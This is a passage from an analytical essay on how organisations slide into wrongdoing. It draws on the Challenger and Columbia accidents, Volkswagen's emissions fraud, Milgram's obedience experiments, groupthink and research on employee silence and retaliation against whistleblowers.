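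The old insistence on numbers worked against the engineers on the evening before the launch. Boisjoly had seen the black grease himself, but he could not quantify his concern. Vaughan thinks NASA was right to demand a rigorous analysis from anyone who wanted to launch, but that the intuition of the people who knew the joint best should have been enough to justify not launching in conditions nobody had met before.

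Her third cause, structural secrecy, explains why nobody outside the group stepped in. The shuttle had 60 million parts. Senior officials questioned the engineers hard in formal reviews before every flight, but they could challenge only what the engineers showed them. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel visited too rarely to notice a trend.

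Marshall's managers sent headquarters a single chart, with no mention of temperature. They may have been trying to keep bad news from their superiors, or the omission may have been a routine result of summarizing. Vaughan points out that summaries always leave things out, and that busy officials rely on them because they cannot read everything. The chart alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Structural secrecy can explain why headquarters knew too little, but it does not rule out that someone was glad to have a reason to leave temperature out.

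On the night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol conferred by telephone, so NASA's staff could not see the faces of the engineers in Utah. They also did not hear the half-hour discussion in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation against launching. Vaughan adds that the engineers did not know that people at the other two sites expected the launch to be cancelled.

### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan had set out to study misconduct. She chose Challenger because she believed that managers had broken safety rules, Davies (1996) reports in *Risk in the rules*. About halfway through a year of reading the hearings, Vaughan decided that the apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she says that a commissioner who questioned one of the managers had not understood NASA's technical language.

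The most important example is that Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell Aldrich that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. This looked like a cover-up to the public. Vaughan argues that NASA's procedures did not require them to report a dispute that had been settled at their own level, and even Allinson concedes that she may be technically correct. Vaughan concluded from this and similar findings that the disaster was a mistake, and that nobody meant any harm or knowingly broke a rule.

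Allinson replies that following the rules is no defence when lives are at risk. In his view, the managers should have broken a rule that kept such a warning from their superiors. Several senior officials testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known.

He also objects to the word "mistake", arguing that it makes a deliberate choice sound like a harmless slip, such as pressing the wrong button. If he is right, Vaughan's own conclusion is an example of the euphemism that Bandura described. His complaint is partly unfair, since she uses the word for an error with terrible consequences and never treats it as trivial. But the word does blur an important difference here, between a slip that anyone might make and a judgement that a more careful person would have avoided.

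Allinson's most serious objection is that the evening before the launch was the first time engineers had recommended against a launch and managers had pushed it through. This was not routine, and no one drifted into it. He exaggerates when he says that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying. There were at most ten people at Thiokol's plant besides the four managers, and nobody asked them to vote. Even so, none of the engineers spoke in favour of launching.

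He also accuses Vaughan of leaving the participants no choice. She wrote that the decision was unlikely to have been different, given the cultures everyone belonged to, and he thinks this turns them into cogs in a machine. He finds evidence of choice in her own book too. She reports that senior officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system, and that engineers had ranked Thiokol's booster design lowest of the four submitted to NASA.

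Vaughan accepts that people made choices, but argues that their situation narrowed the options that seemed reasonable to them. In an article published the same year as Allinson's review, she wrote that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm", though she doubted that punishment alone would prevent another case. She also accepts that political leaders and NASA's top officials prepared the way for the accident, but says that they too intended no harm and saw their decisions as normal.

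She disputes the charge that managers knowingly took the risk. She told Astronomy that the managers had been as surprised as everyone else, "because they thought it was safe to fly". She also found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers had left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters, not a disaster. If men who had argued against the launch did not expect a disaster, it is easier to believe that the men who approved it did not expect one either.

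Vaughan and Allinson are partly answering different questions. The managers certainly knew they were overriding a warning, but that does not show they knew it was correct. Vaughan's explanation is convincing for 1981 to 1985, when engineers and managers accepted the damage together and recorded their reasons. It is weaker for 27 January, because by then the group had split, and four managers redefined acceptable risk in half an hour without their own experts. Years of habit can explain why the managers found the warning hard to believe, but not why nobody at NASA asked whether the engineers had changed their minds.

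### The loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said that he doubted it was the cause and that "we were comfortable with it".

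The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, which had tolerated foam strikes without sufficient engineering grounds. Much as with the O-rings, the design did not allow for foam strikes, but each safe return made the next strike look more normal.

The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's argument because NASA had changed so much in the 17 years since Challenger. The managers most involved in the Challenger decision had retired early or moved to other posts. NASA had rewritten procedures, brought astronauts into management and begun to track anomalies over time. If a few reckless individuals had caused the first accident, the agency should have been safer without them.

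Vaughan blames the second accident on causes that NASA left in place. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over all safety work, but each NASA centre kept its own safety staff, funded by the programmes they were supposed to watch. Congress and the White House cut budgets again, while the International Space Station added deadlines. In the 1990s NASA's administrator adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper".

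Vaughan says that all but one of the organisational causes the board identified for Columbia apply equally to Challenger. The exception is an informal chain of command that had grown up at NASA and made decisions outside the organisation's rules. Her finding that everyone had followed the rules, which was central to calling Challenger a mistake, therefore does not carry over completely to Columbia.

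The board's report was not an independent test of Vaughan's theory either. She worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's members accepted her conclusions and had their own evidence about the foam, but they knew her explanation while they were still looking for one.

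Both cases are disasters, which also makes it hard to judge how dangerous normalisation is. NASA accepted many anomalies in a vehicle with 60 million parts, and most of them caused no deaths. Researchers would have to count the accepted anomalies that turned out to be harmless and those that engineers caught in time. Vaughan makes a similar point about the reforms after Challenger, arguing that nobody notices when they work because the result is an accident that did not happen.

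After the report came out, a woman from NASA broke into tears in front of Vaughan at a lunch in Washington and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

### How corruption becomes routine

NASA's engineers did not think they were doing wrong. In 2003 Blake Ashforth, who had helped bring identification into management research, and Vikas Anand published a theory of how groups come to accept practices they would once have called wrong. They define corruption as the misuse of authority for the gain of a person, a unit or an organisation, so it includes fraud committed to benefit an employer. Their theory has three parts: institutionalisation, rationalisation and socialisation.

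A corrupt act is institutionalised when it becomes a routine that people perform without thinking about whether it is proper. Anand gives the example of a pharmacy company in *Business As Usual*. Medicare, the American public health insurer, wrongly rejected about 10% of the company's claims and did not correct its errors, so a company official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The official eventually left, but by then duplication was part of the procedure, and the clerk who typed in the claims did not know why she entered some of them twice.

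The company submitted false claims and made itself the judge of what it was owed. It rationalised this by saying that it took only what Medicare owed it. Out of 100 genuine claims, Medicare paid 90. With ten duplicates added and the same rate of rejection, it would pay 99 out of 110, which is still fewer than the 100 genuine claims. The excuse was dangerous because an honest person could believe it. Anand says that an excuse does not have to persuade outsiders, as long as the group accepts it.

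Socialisation keeps the practice going after the people who started it have left. Older colleagues befriend newcomers, show them what to do, and encourage them to put any doubts down to inexperience. They may praise a newcomer who has learned a corrupt practice as "aggressive" or "loyal". In such a group, people may do wrong out of loyalty and also be called loyal for doing it. Ashforth and Anand believe that all three processes must be present for corruption to last. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized*, emphasises how hard it then is to stop.

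The clerk did not know she was helping to commit a fraud, but the theory also applies to people who do know. Anand, Ashforth and Joshi (2004), in *Business as usual*, write that scandals such as Enron usually involved the "knowing cooperation" of many employees who were caring parents and gave to charity. They attribute this partly to rationalisation.

Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, found a workplace where everyone knew about the deception and most people seem to have enjoyed it. The company, which they call VoiceTel, answered telephones for other businesses, and its receptionists pretended to be sitting in the client's office. Jenkins and Delbridge interviewed 66 staff, including 48 receptionists, 30 of whom talked about lying. Many had felt uncomfortable at first, but they learned from colleagues, told themselves that they were giving good service and hurting nobody,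 and eventually took pride in lying well. Managers encouraged a family atmosphere in which staff repaid trust with trust, much like the reciprocity in Umphress and Bingham's surveys.

The VoiceTel study shows that people can knowingly deceive someone and regard it as an ordinary part of the job. The receptionists had better excuses than most, though, because VoiceTel broke no law and its lies did little damage. The researchers had also gone there to study something else, and they relied on people's memories of how their feelings had changed.

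### How far this fits Volkswagen

Vaughan's account seems at first not to fit Volkswagen, because employees there hid what they were doing, and people who hide a practice must at least suspect that outsiders would condemn it. Volkswagen supervisors told engineers to destroy a document, and employees later deleted thousands more. NASA's engineers, by contrast, reported the O-ring damage in formal reviews and kept the paperwork, so Vaughan could consult more than 200,000 documents.

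Volkswagen's secrecy was different too. In 2014, the executive Oliver Schmidt reportedly kept a damaging study from his colleagues on purpose, and the structure of the company is not to blame for that kind of secrecy. Information also stays hidden in large companies without anyone intending it, and some of the staff who filled in the American applications may not have known what the software did.

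Vaughan offers a way to extend her theory to fraud. She cites the price-fixing executives in Geis's study, who knew they were breaking the law but did not think of themselves as deviant because their whole industry did the same. She suggests that many offenders never need an excuse, because they have never thought of their behaviour as wrong. A Volkswagen engineer could likewise have known that American law banned the defeat device but regarded the ban as a technicality. This would explain why some staff discussed the software so freely by email. One wrote in 2013 that the function was "probably truly watertight", and he sounds pleased with his work.

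The defeat device became normal enough at Volkswagen for work to continue, but people apparently never stopped worrying about it. Employees were still raising concerns when the engineers added the steering-wheel check, years after the first protests, and someone asked for a more senior manager to approve the device.

Ashforth and Anand's theory fits better, at least for the later years. Some engineers may have seen the defeat device as a stopgap in 2007, but Volkswagen put it into one model year after another. Engineers who had once argued over whether to cheat were later solving the practical problems of cheating. This is close to what the theory calls institutionalisation.

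Vaughan describes how people who join a group late may see that something is wrong, then go along with it once they hear the reasons and learn that "this is the way we do it here". The clearest example of a newcomer is the head of engine development who arrived in October 2011. When engineers explained the software to him, he could have stopped the cheating, but he ordered them to destroy their document. Colleagues may have persuaded him that the practice was acceptable, but his order suggests that he had mainly learned that it was secret.

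Rationalisation is the part of this process with the least evidence. Volkswagen's engineers presumably justified nine years of cheating to themselves, perhaps by thinking that other carmakers did the same or that the American limits were unreasonable. The company's admissions and the prosecutors' documents record what employees did and knew, but did not need to cover how employees justified it to one another.

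Neither theory explains Volkswagen's 2006 decision very well. NASA's standards slipped a little at a time, and the pharmacy's clerk inherited a routine. The engineers who first worked on the defeat device for Volkswagen's American cars had no such routine. They heard colleagues object and went ahead anyway, on a manager's instructions.

Gradual change may explain more about the concealment, because each false statement to the regulators made the next one harder to avoid. But if the August 2015 email that prosecutors attribute to Schmidt is genuine, he could still tell that hiding the device meant lying.

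## Authority and agreement in the group

The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the defeat device in 2006 kept working on it after a manager told them to. At Thiokol, Robert Lund dropped his recommendation against launching after his superior, Jerald Mason, asked him to put on his management hat. People can give way like this without feeling devoted to the company or thinking the practice is normal. They may do it simply because someone in charge wants them to, or because everyone around them seems to agree.

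### Milgram's experiment

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, wanted to know how far ordinary people would go if instructed to hurt a stranger. Milgram (1963) describes the first version of his experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man drew lots with an accountant who worked for Milgram but posed as another volunteer. Milgram had rigged the draw so that the recruit always became the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner".

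The learner sat in the next room, strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and gave him a shock for each mistake that seemed real but was fake, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then went silent.

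If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four "prods" in a fixed order. He first asked the teacher politely to go on, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26, or 65%, continued to 450. Psychology students at Yale had predicted that about 1% would go that far, and the psychiatrists Milgram mentions in *The Perils of Obedience* had expected one person in a thousand to do so.

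The men had little to lose by refusing. The experimenter could not punish them and had told them they would keep their $4.50 whatever happened. They also recognized the moral question. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it," but obeyed to the end.

### What changed obedience

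Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment in 1961 and 1962. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of them in *Meta-Milgram*, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 went to the end. That is 44%, so most people in the series refused at some point. These are some of the versions:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
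| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
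| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

Explicit instructions made the most difference. In a logistic regression on all 21 versions, leaving the shock level to the participants divided the odds of going to the end by about 16 (coefficient −2.79). Someone with a 65% chance of going to the end under instructions would have had about a 10% chance without them. This is good evidence that few participants wanted to hurt the learner.

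The first version in the table probably most resembles work in a large company. The participant read out the word pairs while a colleague, who was in on the experiment, gave the shocks, and almost nobody refused. At Volkswagen, too, many people contributed to the fraud without personally giving a false answer to a regulator.

Smaller differences between the versions are less reliable. Nick Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often say that obedience fell when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport because it lost Yale's prestige. In Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed, compared with 26 in the matching version at Yale. But when Milgram repeated the Yale version with different actors, 20 obeyed, so changing the actors made nearly as much difference as changing the building.

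The 65% obedience rate also depends on how Milgram designed the experiment. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic studies, cites historical research suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high rates. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods.

### Instruments or followers

Milgram thought that people usually direct their own behaviour and feel responsible for it. But when they accept someone else's authority, they may enter what he called the agentic state and see themselves as instruments of that person's will. They may still feel distress, but they no longer feel fully responsible, and they concentrate on doing the job properly.

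Milgram asked his participants to divide the responsibility for the learner's suffering. Those who had refused to go on blamed mainly themselves, as his theory implies. But those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, which is weak support for the idea that they had entered an "agentic state" and handed responsibility over to him. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend the agentic state in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, arguing that people may have begun to blame themselves only after the session.

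In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher reject the idea that Milgram's participants obeyed blindly. They argue that participants heard opposite demands from the experimenter and the learner and had to choose between them. Their theory, engaged followership, is that people carry out harmful instructions because they share the purpose of the person giving them. Participants would continue if they identified with the experimenter and his science, and stop if they identified with the learner as an ordinary member of the public. Engaged followership applies social identity theory, the basis of the research on loyalty to employers, to a relationship that lasted less than an hour.

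Milgram linked his findings to Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Arendt portrayed Eichmann as a diligent bureaucrat, but later historians have found that he worked with zeal and initiative, and that he challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when he thought Himmler was not extreme enough.

### The evidence for shared purpose

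Milgram never measured how far participants identified with the experimenter or the learner, so Reicher, Haslam and Smith estimated it in *Working Toward the Experimenter*. They gave social psychologists and students descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment and asked how far each version would make a participant identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience correlated strongly with both ratings. It was higher in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner. However, social psychologists usually know which versions produced the most obedience, and this may have influenced their ratings.

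For *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five versions with 14 professional actors. Each actor developed a character with a film director and knew that the character had volunteered for a psychology experiment, but not which one. They went to 301 volts on average, compared with 345 in Milgram's matching versions. Afterwards they rated their identification with the experimenter and the learner from 0 to 10. The correlations with the highest shock they gave were:

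- 0.36 for identification with the experimenter, which was not statistically significant
- −0.59 for identification with the learner
- 0.56 for the difference between the two ratings

With only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure runs from about 0.04 to 0.84, so the true link could be very weak or very strong. The actors gave their ratings after the session, in an interview with Haslam or Reicher, and someone who had just refused to hurt the learner would naturally report feeling close to him. The clearest result is that sympathy for the learner was associated with stopping. Milgram could have accepted this too, since he found that people obeyed less when the learner was nearer.

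The prods are better evidence against blind obedience. Only the fourth is plainly an order. Ten of the actors heard it, and nine stopped at once. One of the nine answered, "Everybody's got a choice, mate." Milgram's own participants also nearly always refused at that point.

Anyone who hears the fourth prod has already resisted three, so they may have been about to stop anyway. Haslam and Reicher therefore ran another experiment in which different people heard different prods. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Questioning authority* that the prod that appealed to the needs of the experiment worked best, and that people complied less the more a prod resembled an order. The task was online, however, and Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody in it harmed anyone or faced real pressure from an authority.

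They also argue that a polite request from someone in authority can work as an implicit command. They think the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. That explanation fits recent versions of the experiment better than the original, since the assurance in Milgram's 1963 article is about keeping the money.

### Objections from newer experiments

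Grzyb and Dolinski think experts' ratings of the different versions of Milgram's experiment contradict engaged followership. In the best-known version, in which the learner complains of heart trouble, the experts expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, but about two-thirds of participants obeyed the experimenter. This is a problem for the simplest form of the theory, in which people follow whichever person they identify with more. It is less of a problem for the correlations between identification and obedience, which only require the two to rise and fall together.

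Grzyb, Dolinski and others also reported a finding that is harder to answer. People obeyed as much when the study was described as a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was science. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) had reported some evidence to the contrary in *Engaged followership and toxic science*. In two of their online studies, people completed more of a harmful task when they thought it would advance neuroscience than when they thought it would advance social science, but a third study did not repeat the result.

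In their 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski had 40 people teach the learner before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. The researchers ended the procedure at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Nine of the teachers and four of the examiners refused to go that far. That difference could easily be chance, but the experimenter also had to prod the teachers more often. Grzyb and Dolinski take this as a sign that the teachers felt more responsible for the learner, but they did not measure responsibility, and the teachers may have just liked him more.

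A third explanation is that people dread confrontation. Milgram wrote that his participants were afraid of seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which an average of about 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant defying the experimenter to his face, compared with 11% where it did not.

### What participants said, and what the tapes show

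Researchers have also studied 91 conversations that the experimenters recorded with participants straight after the sessions. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* reports that most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner was not being harmed. They may still have believed the shocks were real. Participants in the first version rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.4 out of 14, but the experimenter had assured them there would be no permanent damage.

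Few of the interviewed participants mentioned a commitment to science, which is a problem for the theory of engaged followership. Haslam and Reicher (2018) replied that the interviewers had in effect accused participants of behaving badly, so the participants defended themselves instead of discussing science. They also argued that trusting the experimenter to prevent serious harm is itself a sign of shared identity. The first reply is reasonable, but the second makes the theory hard to test, because people can trust a doctor or a pilot without sharing any purpose with them beyond staying safe.

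*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the newest analysis, in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings to check how carefully participants ran the memory test. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed every step throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of the sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually quit. Most often they read the next question while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it.

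Someone devoted to the research should have tried to keep the test valid. The recordings do not fit the agentic state perfectly either, because a person absorbed in following instructions would presumably follow all of them. Part of the gap between the two groups may exist because mistakes became more common as the protests grew louder, and those who quit never reached the last shocks. The recordings also cannot show whether people skipped steps out of panic or indifference. But they do suggest that many obedient participants wanted to finish more than they wanted to advance science.

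### Groupthink

Milgram's experiment looked at one person facing an authority, while the psychologist Irving Janis was interested in what goes wrong among colleagues. In the early 1970s he introduced the term groupthink for poor decisions made by a close group whose members value agreement above critical examination. He thought it was most likely when the group was under stress, cut off from outsiders, and led by someone who had made a preference clear.

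Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is right. They explain away warnings and look down on opponents. People with doubts keep quiet, the others take their silence for agreement, and anyone who objects comes under pressure. Some members, whom Janis called mindguards, keep unwelcome information from the group.

These symptoms are easy to find in the Challenger case. Mason put pressure on Lund, nobody answered when Stanley Reinartz asked for objections, and Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy did not tell Arnold Aldrich about the dispute. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists three works that had applied the theory to the launch by 1991. In the most systematic of them, *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tried to quantify the evidence by coding statements in the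 Rogers Commission's report as for or against groupthink. They found more statements for it than against it.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the commission wrote its report to explain a disaster and naturally concentrated on failures of communication. Esser and Lindoerfer also had no comparable record of a launch that NASA sensibly postponed, and some group members may have kept quiet in such cases too. *Alive and Well After 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, concludes that studies of famous cases have mainly helped develop the theory.

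Later writers extended the idea of groupthink further. Dimitroff, Schmidt and Bond (2005), in *Organizational behavior and disaster*, blame it for the loss of both Challenger and Columbia and describe it as entrenched at NASA. Janis used the word for something that happens in a small group, and when it is applied to an agency with thousands of employees, it means little more than a culture in which people do not listen.

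A wish for harmony also explains the teleconference poorly. The call linked three places and two organisations, one of which was the other's customer, so the participants were hardly a close group. The engineers also objected openly and at length. Nobody spoke up at the end, but this may have been due more to the telephone than to such a wish, because the engineers did not know that people at the other places expected a cancellation.

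Diane Vaughan's explanation, based on rules and culture, also accounts for Boisjoly's silence. NASA wanted numbers that he did not have, and the procedures left the decision to managers. On this view, he would have fallen silent even among people he disliked.

Groupthink fits Thiokol's private discussion better, though at most it might describe what happened among the four managers. The participants were colleagues in a hurry, and Mason's preference was obvious. But Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing in front of him until they saw it was useless, and the four managers then decided without asking the engineers to vote. A group that valued agreement above everything would have tried to persuade the engineers, but these managers had the authority to decide without their agreement.

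The same review mentions prospect theory as an alternative. According to this theory, people take bigger risks when every option looks like a loss. If Thiokol's managers saw a delay as a certain loss and a disaster as unlikely, they might have gambled on launching, regardless of how well they got on.

### When a subordinate disagrees

Suppose an engineer tells his manager that a plan is wrong, but the manager wants to go ahead. If Milgram is right, the engineer will usually follow a clear instruction, unhappily, and feel that the manager is now responsible. According to the theory of engaged followership, the manager has to persuade him that the plan serves something they both care about, and ordering him to do it may make him refuse. If groupthink is at work, he will probably soon stop objecting because he does not want to spoil the group's agreement. If he dreads confrontation, he may object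 while the question is open but stop once he would have to defy someone to his face.

Mason appealed to Lund's role as a manager rather than giving him an order, much as Milgram's second prod appealed to the needs of the experiment, and Lund changed his mind. This is the best evidence for engaged followership in either case. But Mason was also Lund's boss, so Lund may have taken the remark as an implicit command. Lund's own explanation was that he could not prove the seals would fail, which involves neither engaged followership nor obedience.

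Boisjoly never came to share the managers' purpose the night before the launch, yet he testified that he would not take away management's right to decide. This resembles Milgram's idea that people accept an authority's right to direct them, though Boisjoly did not carry out the decision himself. His behavior also fits a dread of confrontation, because he argued freely inside Thiokol but fell silent when speaking would have meant contradicting his managers in front of NASA. McDonald, who kept arguing, was at Kennedy, over a thousand miles from his own superiors. Milgram's participants also resisted more when the experimenter was out of the room, but the parallel is loose because McDonald had NASA's managers beside him.

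Once Lund had given way, none of the managers in the private discussion argued for delay. In the version of Milgram's experiment where two experimenters disagreed, only 4 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. If Kilminster, for example, had stuck to his earlier refusal to go against the engineers, Lund would also have had a manager's authority on his side.

Groupthink fits the Volkswagen case worst of all. The engineers objected in 2006, some employees raised concerns again over the steering-wheel check, and a superior settled the matter each time. The head of engine development overruled the 2006 objection without appealing to any ideal, yet the work continued. This fits Milgram's account better than Haslam and Reicher's, unless the engineers already cared so much about selling the car that they needed no persuading. When employees later asked someone more senior to decide,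 they may have wanted an authority to take responsibility, and they may also have wanted protection in case regulators found out.

Obedience explains less of what Volkswagen's engineers did next. Haslam and Reicher point out that Milgram's participants had little chance to show initiative because they could only press a switch. Volkswagen's engineers had years to show initiative. A manager could order them to keep the device, but they had to work out for themselves how to use the steering wheel to detect that a car was being tested.

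## Fear for careers, silence and dissent

At the end of the Challenger teleconference, Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with launching. The engineers who had argued against it all evening said nothing. They may have been deferring to their managers, or they may have thought another objection would hurt them and achieve nothing. Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern with someone who could act on it, and "silence" to mean withholding it.

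### What an employee weighs

Before speaking up, employees estimate what will happen to them if they do, according to Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. The estimate can be written as a comparison. An employee speaks if

qB > rC + S

where q is the chance that speaking will change the decision, B is how much he wants it changed, r is the chance of retaliation, C is what retaliation would cost him, and S is the loss of his colleagues' regard, which he may suffer even if nobody punishes him.

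Suppose an engineer would give up a year's salary to stop a fraud, but thinks speaking up has only a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. Speaking up is then worth 1.2 months' salary to him. If he also sees a one-in-twenty chance of losing his job, which would cost him two years' salary, the expected cost is also 1.2 months' salary. Since the two are equal, a little coolness from his colleagues is enough to keep him quiet, even if he isn't terrified.

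Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people remember frightening examples more easily, so they may overestimate r. Someone who thinks he has a duty to object may not work out the odds at all.

The three researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important matter with a superior. They gave these reasons, among others, and most gave more than one:

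| What they feared or expected | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| No effect on the decision | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm to someone else | 20% |

Fewer people mentioned punishment than mentioned being labelled, but a label can also harm a career. Colleagues stop sharing information with a "troublemaker", his work gets worse, and his career suffers even though nobody decided to punish him. A chemist at a biotechnology firm said that her managers "valued loyalty above all else" and that people who avoided controversy moved up. An outsider could easily mistake their caution for loyalty.

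Forty business students at one university are a small and unusual sample. Most of their stories were about incompetent colleagues, inefficient procedures or pay, and only 20% mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The interviews also concentrated on occasions when people had kept quiet, so they can't show whether people who speak up have fewer fears or have the same fears and are more willing to act despite them.

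### How silence spreads

Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also keeping quiet. Morrison and Milliken (2000) had already proposed in *Organizational silence* that silence can become the normal response of a whole workforce.

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace employees' silence to managers who dislike hearing bad news from below. Such managers often also believe that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They don't ask for opinions and get annoyed when they hear unwelcome ones. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

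Employees who fear reprisals for speaking up may be wrong about the risk. If someone criticises a policy and later misses a promotion for an unrelated reason, colleagues may gossip that it was a punishment. Employees may therefore be afraid in a company with very few reprisals, and a manager who has never punished anyone may not realise that people are afraid of him.

Some silence involves little fear. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews and surveys to study taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. These beliefs kept people from making even suggestions that would have helped the company, and they helped predict silence beyond what other known causes explained. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, the two researchers found that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of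 inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

They measured five such beliefs, which are listed in *Implicit voice theories* (2012) on the blog From the pages. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticise, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they must not go over the boss's head, that they must not embarrass him, and that speaking will damage their careers.

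Four of the five rules fit the Challenger teleconference even without a threat to anyone's job. Boisjoly had no numbers to support his concern. To answer Reinartz, he would have had to contradict his own managers in front of their customer. McDonald did not go over Reinartz's head to Aldrich. Mulloy had signed the earlier waivers, so criticism of the seals was also criticism of him. An engineer who had absorbed these rules could have kept quiet that night and felt that he was behaving properly.

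### How often whistleblowers suffer

Estimates of retaliation vary widely depending on whom researchers ask. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 federal employees. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds in large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

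The lower figure probably leaves out some of the worst cases, because the survey no longer went to anyone who had been driven out of government. The higher figure comes from frauds big enough to make the news, where the company had the most to lose. Both figures rely on whistleblowers' own judgment of why they were treated badly, and an employee may blame his report for a poor review he would have received anyway.

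Both figures describe people who spoke up, and they may also understate the risk for those who stayed silent. Employees are more likely to speak up when they expect to be heard fairly, so those who keep quiet may work for worse managers.

### Boisjoly and McDonald after their testimony

When NASA officials testified to the Rogers Commission, McDonald interrupted them to give his own account of the night before the launch. Boisjoly also testified. Thiokol then took him off space work and in effect demoted McDonald. On 16 May 1986 the company's senior executives met the two men and blamed them for its bad publicity.

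Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him. One warned that he would leave his children on Boisjoly's doorstep if Boisjoly ruined Thiokol. Boisjoly suffered from depression, insomnia and severe headaches. He brought two lawsuits against Thiokol, and courts dismissed both. After leaving the company, he set up a forensic engineering firm and lectured on ethics. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility in 1988.

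McDonald did better at first. Members of Congress introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from federal contracts because of how it had treated its witnesses. The company then promoted McDonald to vice-president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. NASA flew the new version from 1988 until the shuttle programme ended in 2011. But people at Thiokol still resented his testimony, and he spent the 1990s on less prominent work before retiring in 2001.

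Both men had criticised the seals inside Thiokol without any reported punishment, and the serious trouble began when they told outsiders. Their later careers are therefore not evidence that fear of retaliation silenced anyone on 27 January, though any Thiokol engineer who saw what happened to them would have had good reason to be afraid afterwards. The colleague's remark also suggests that he was worried about feeding his children, and to Boisjoly it would have sounded like an accusation of disloyalty.

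### Cheating to stay in the group

Fear can lead people to take part in wrongdoing as well as keep quiet about it. Stefan Thau and colleagues (2015) argued that employees who think their group may exclude them will do wrong on its behalf to prove their value.

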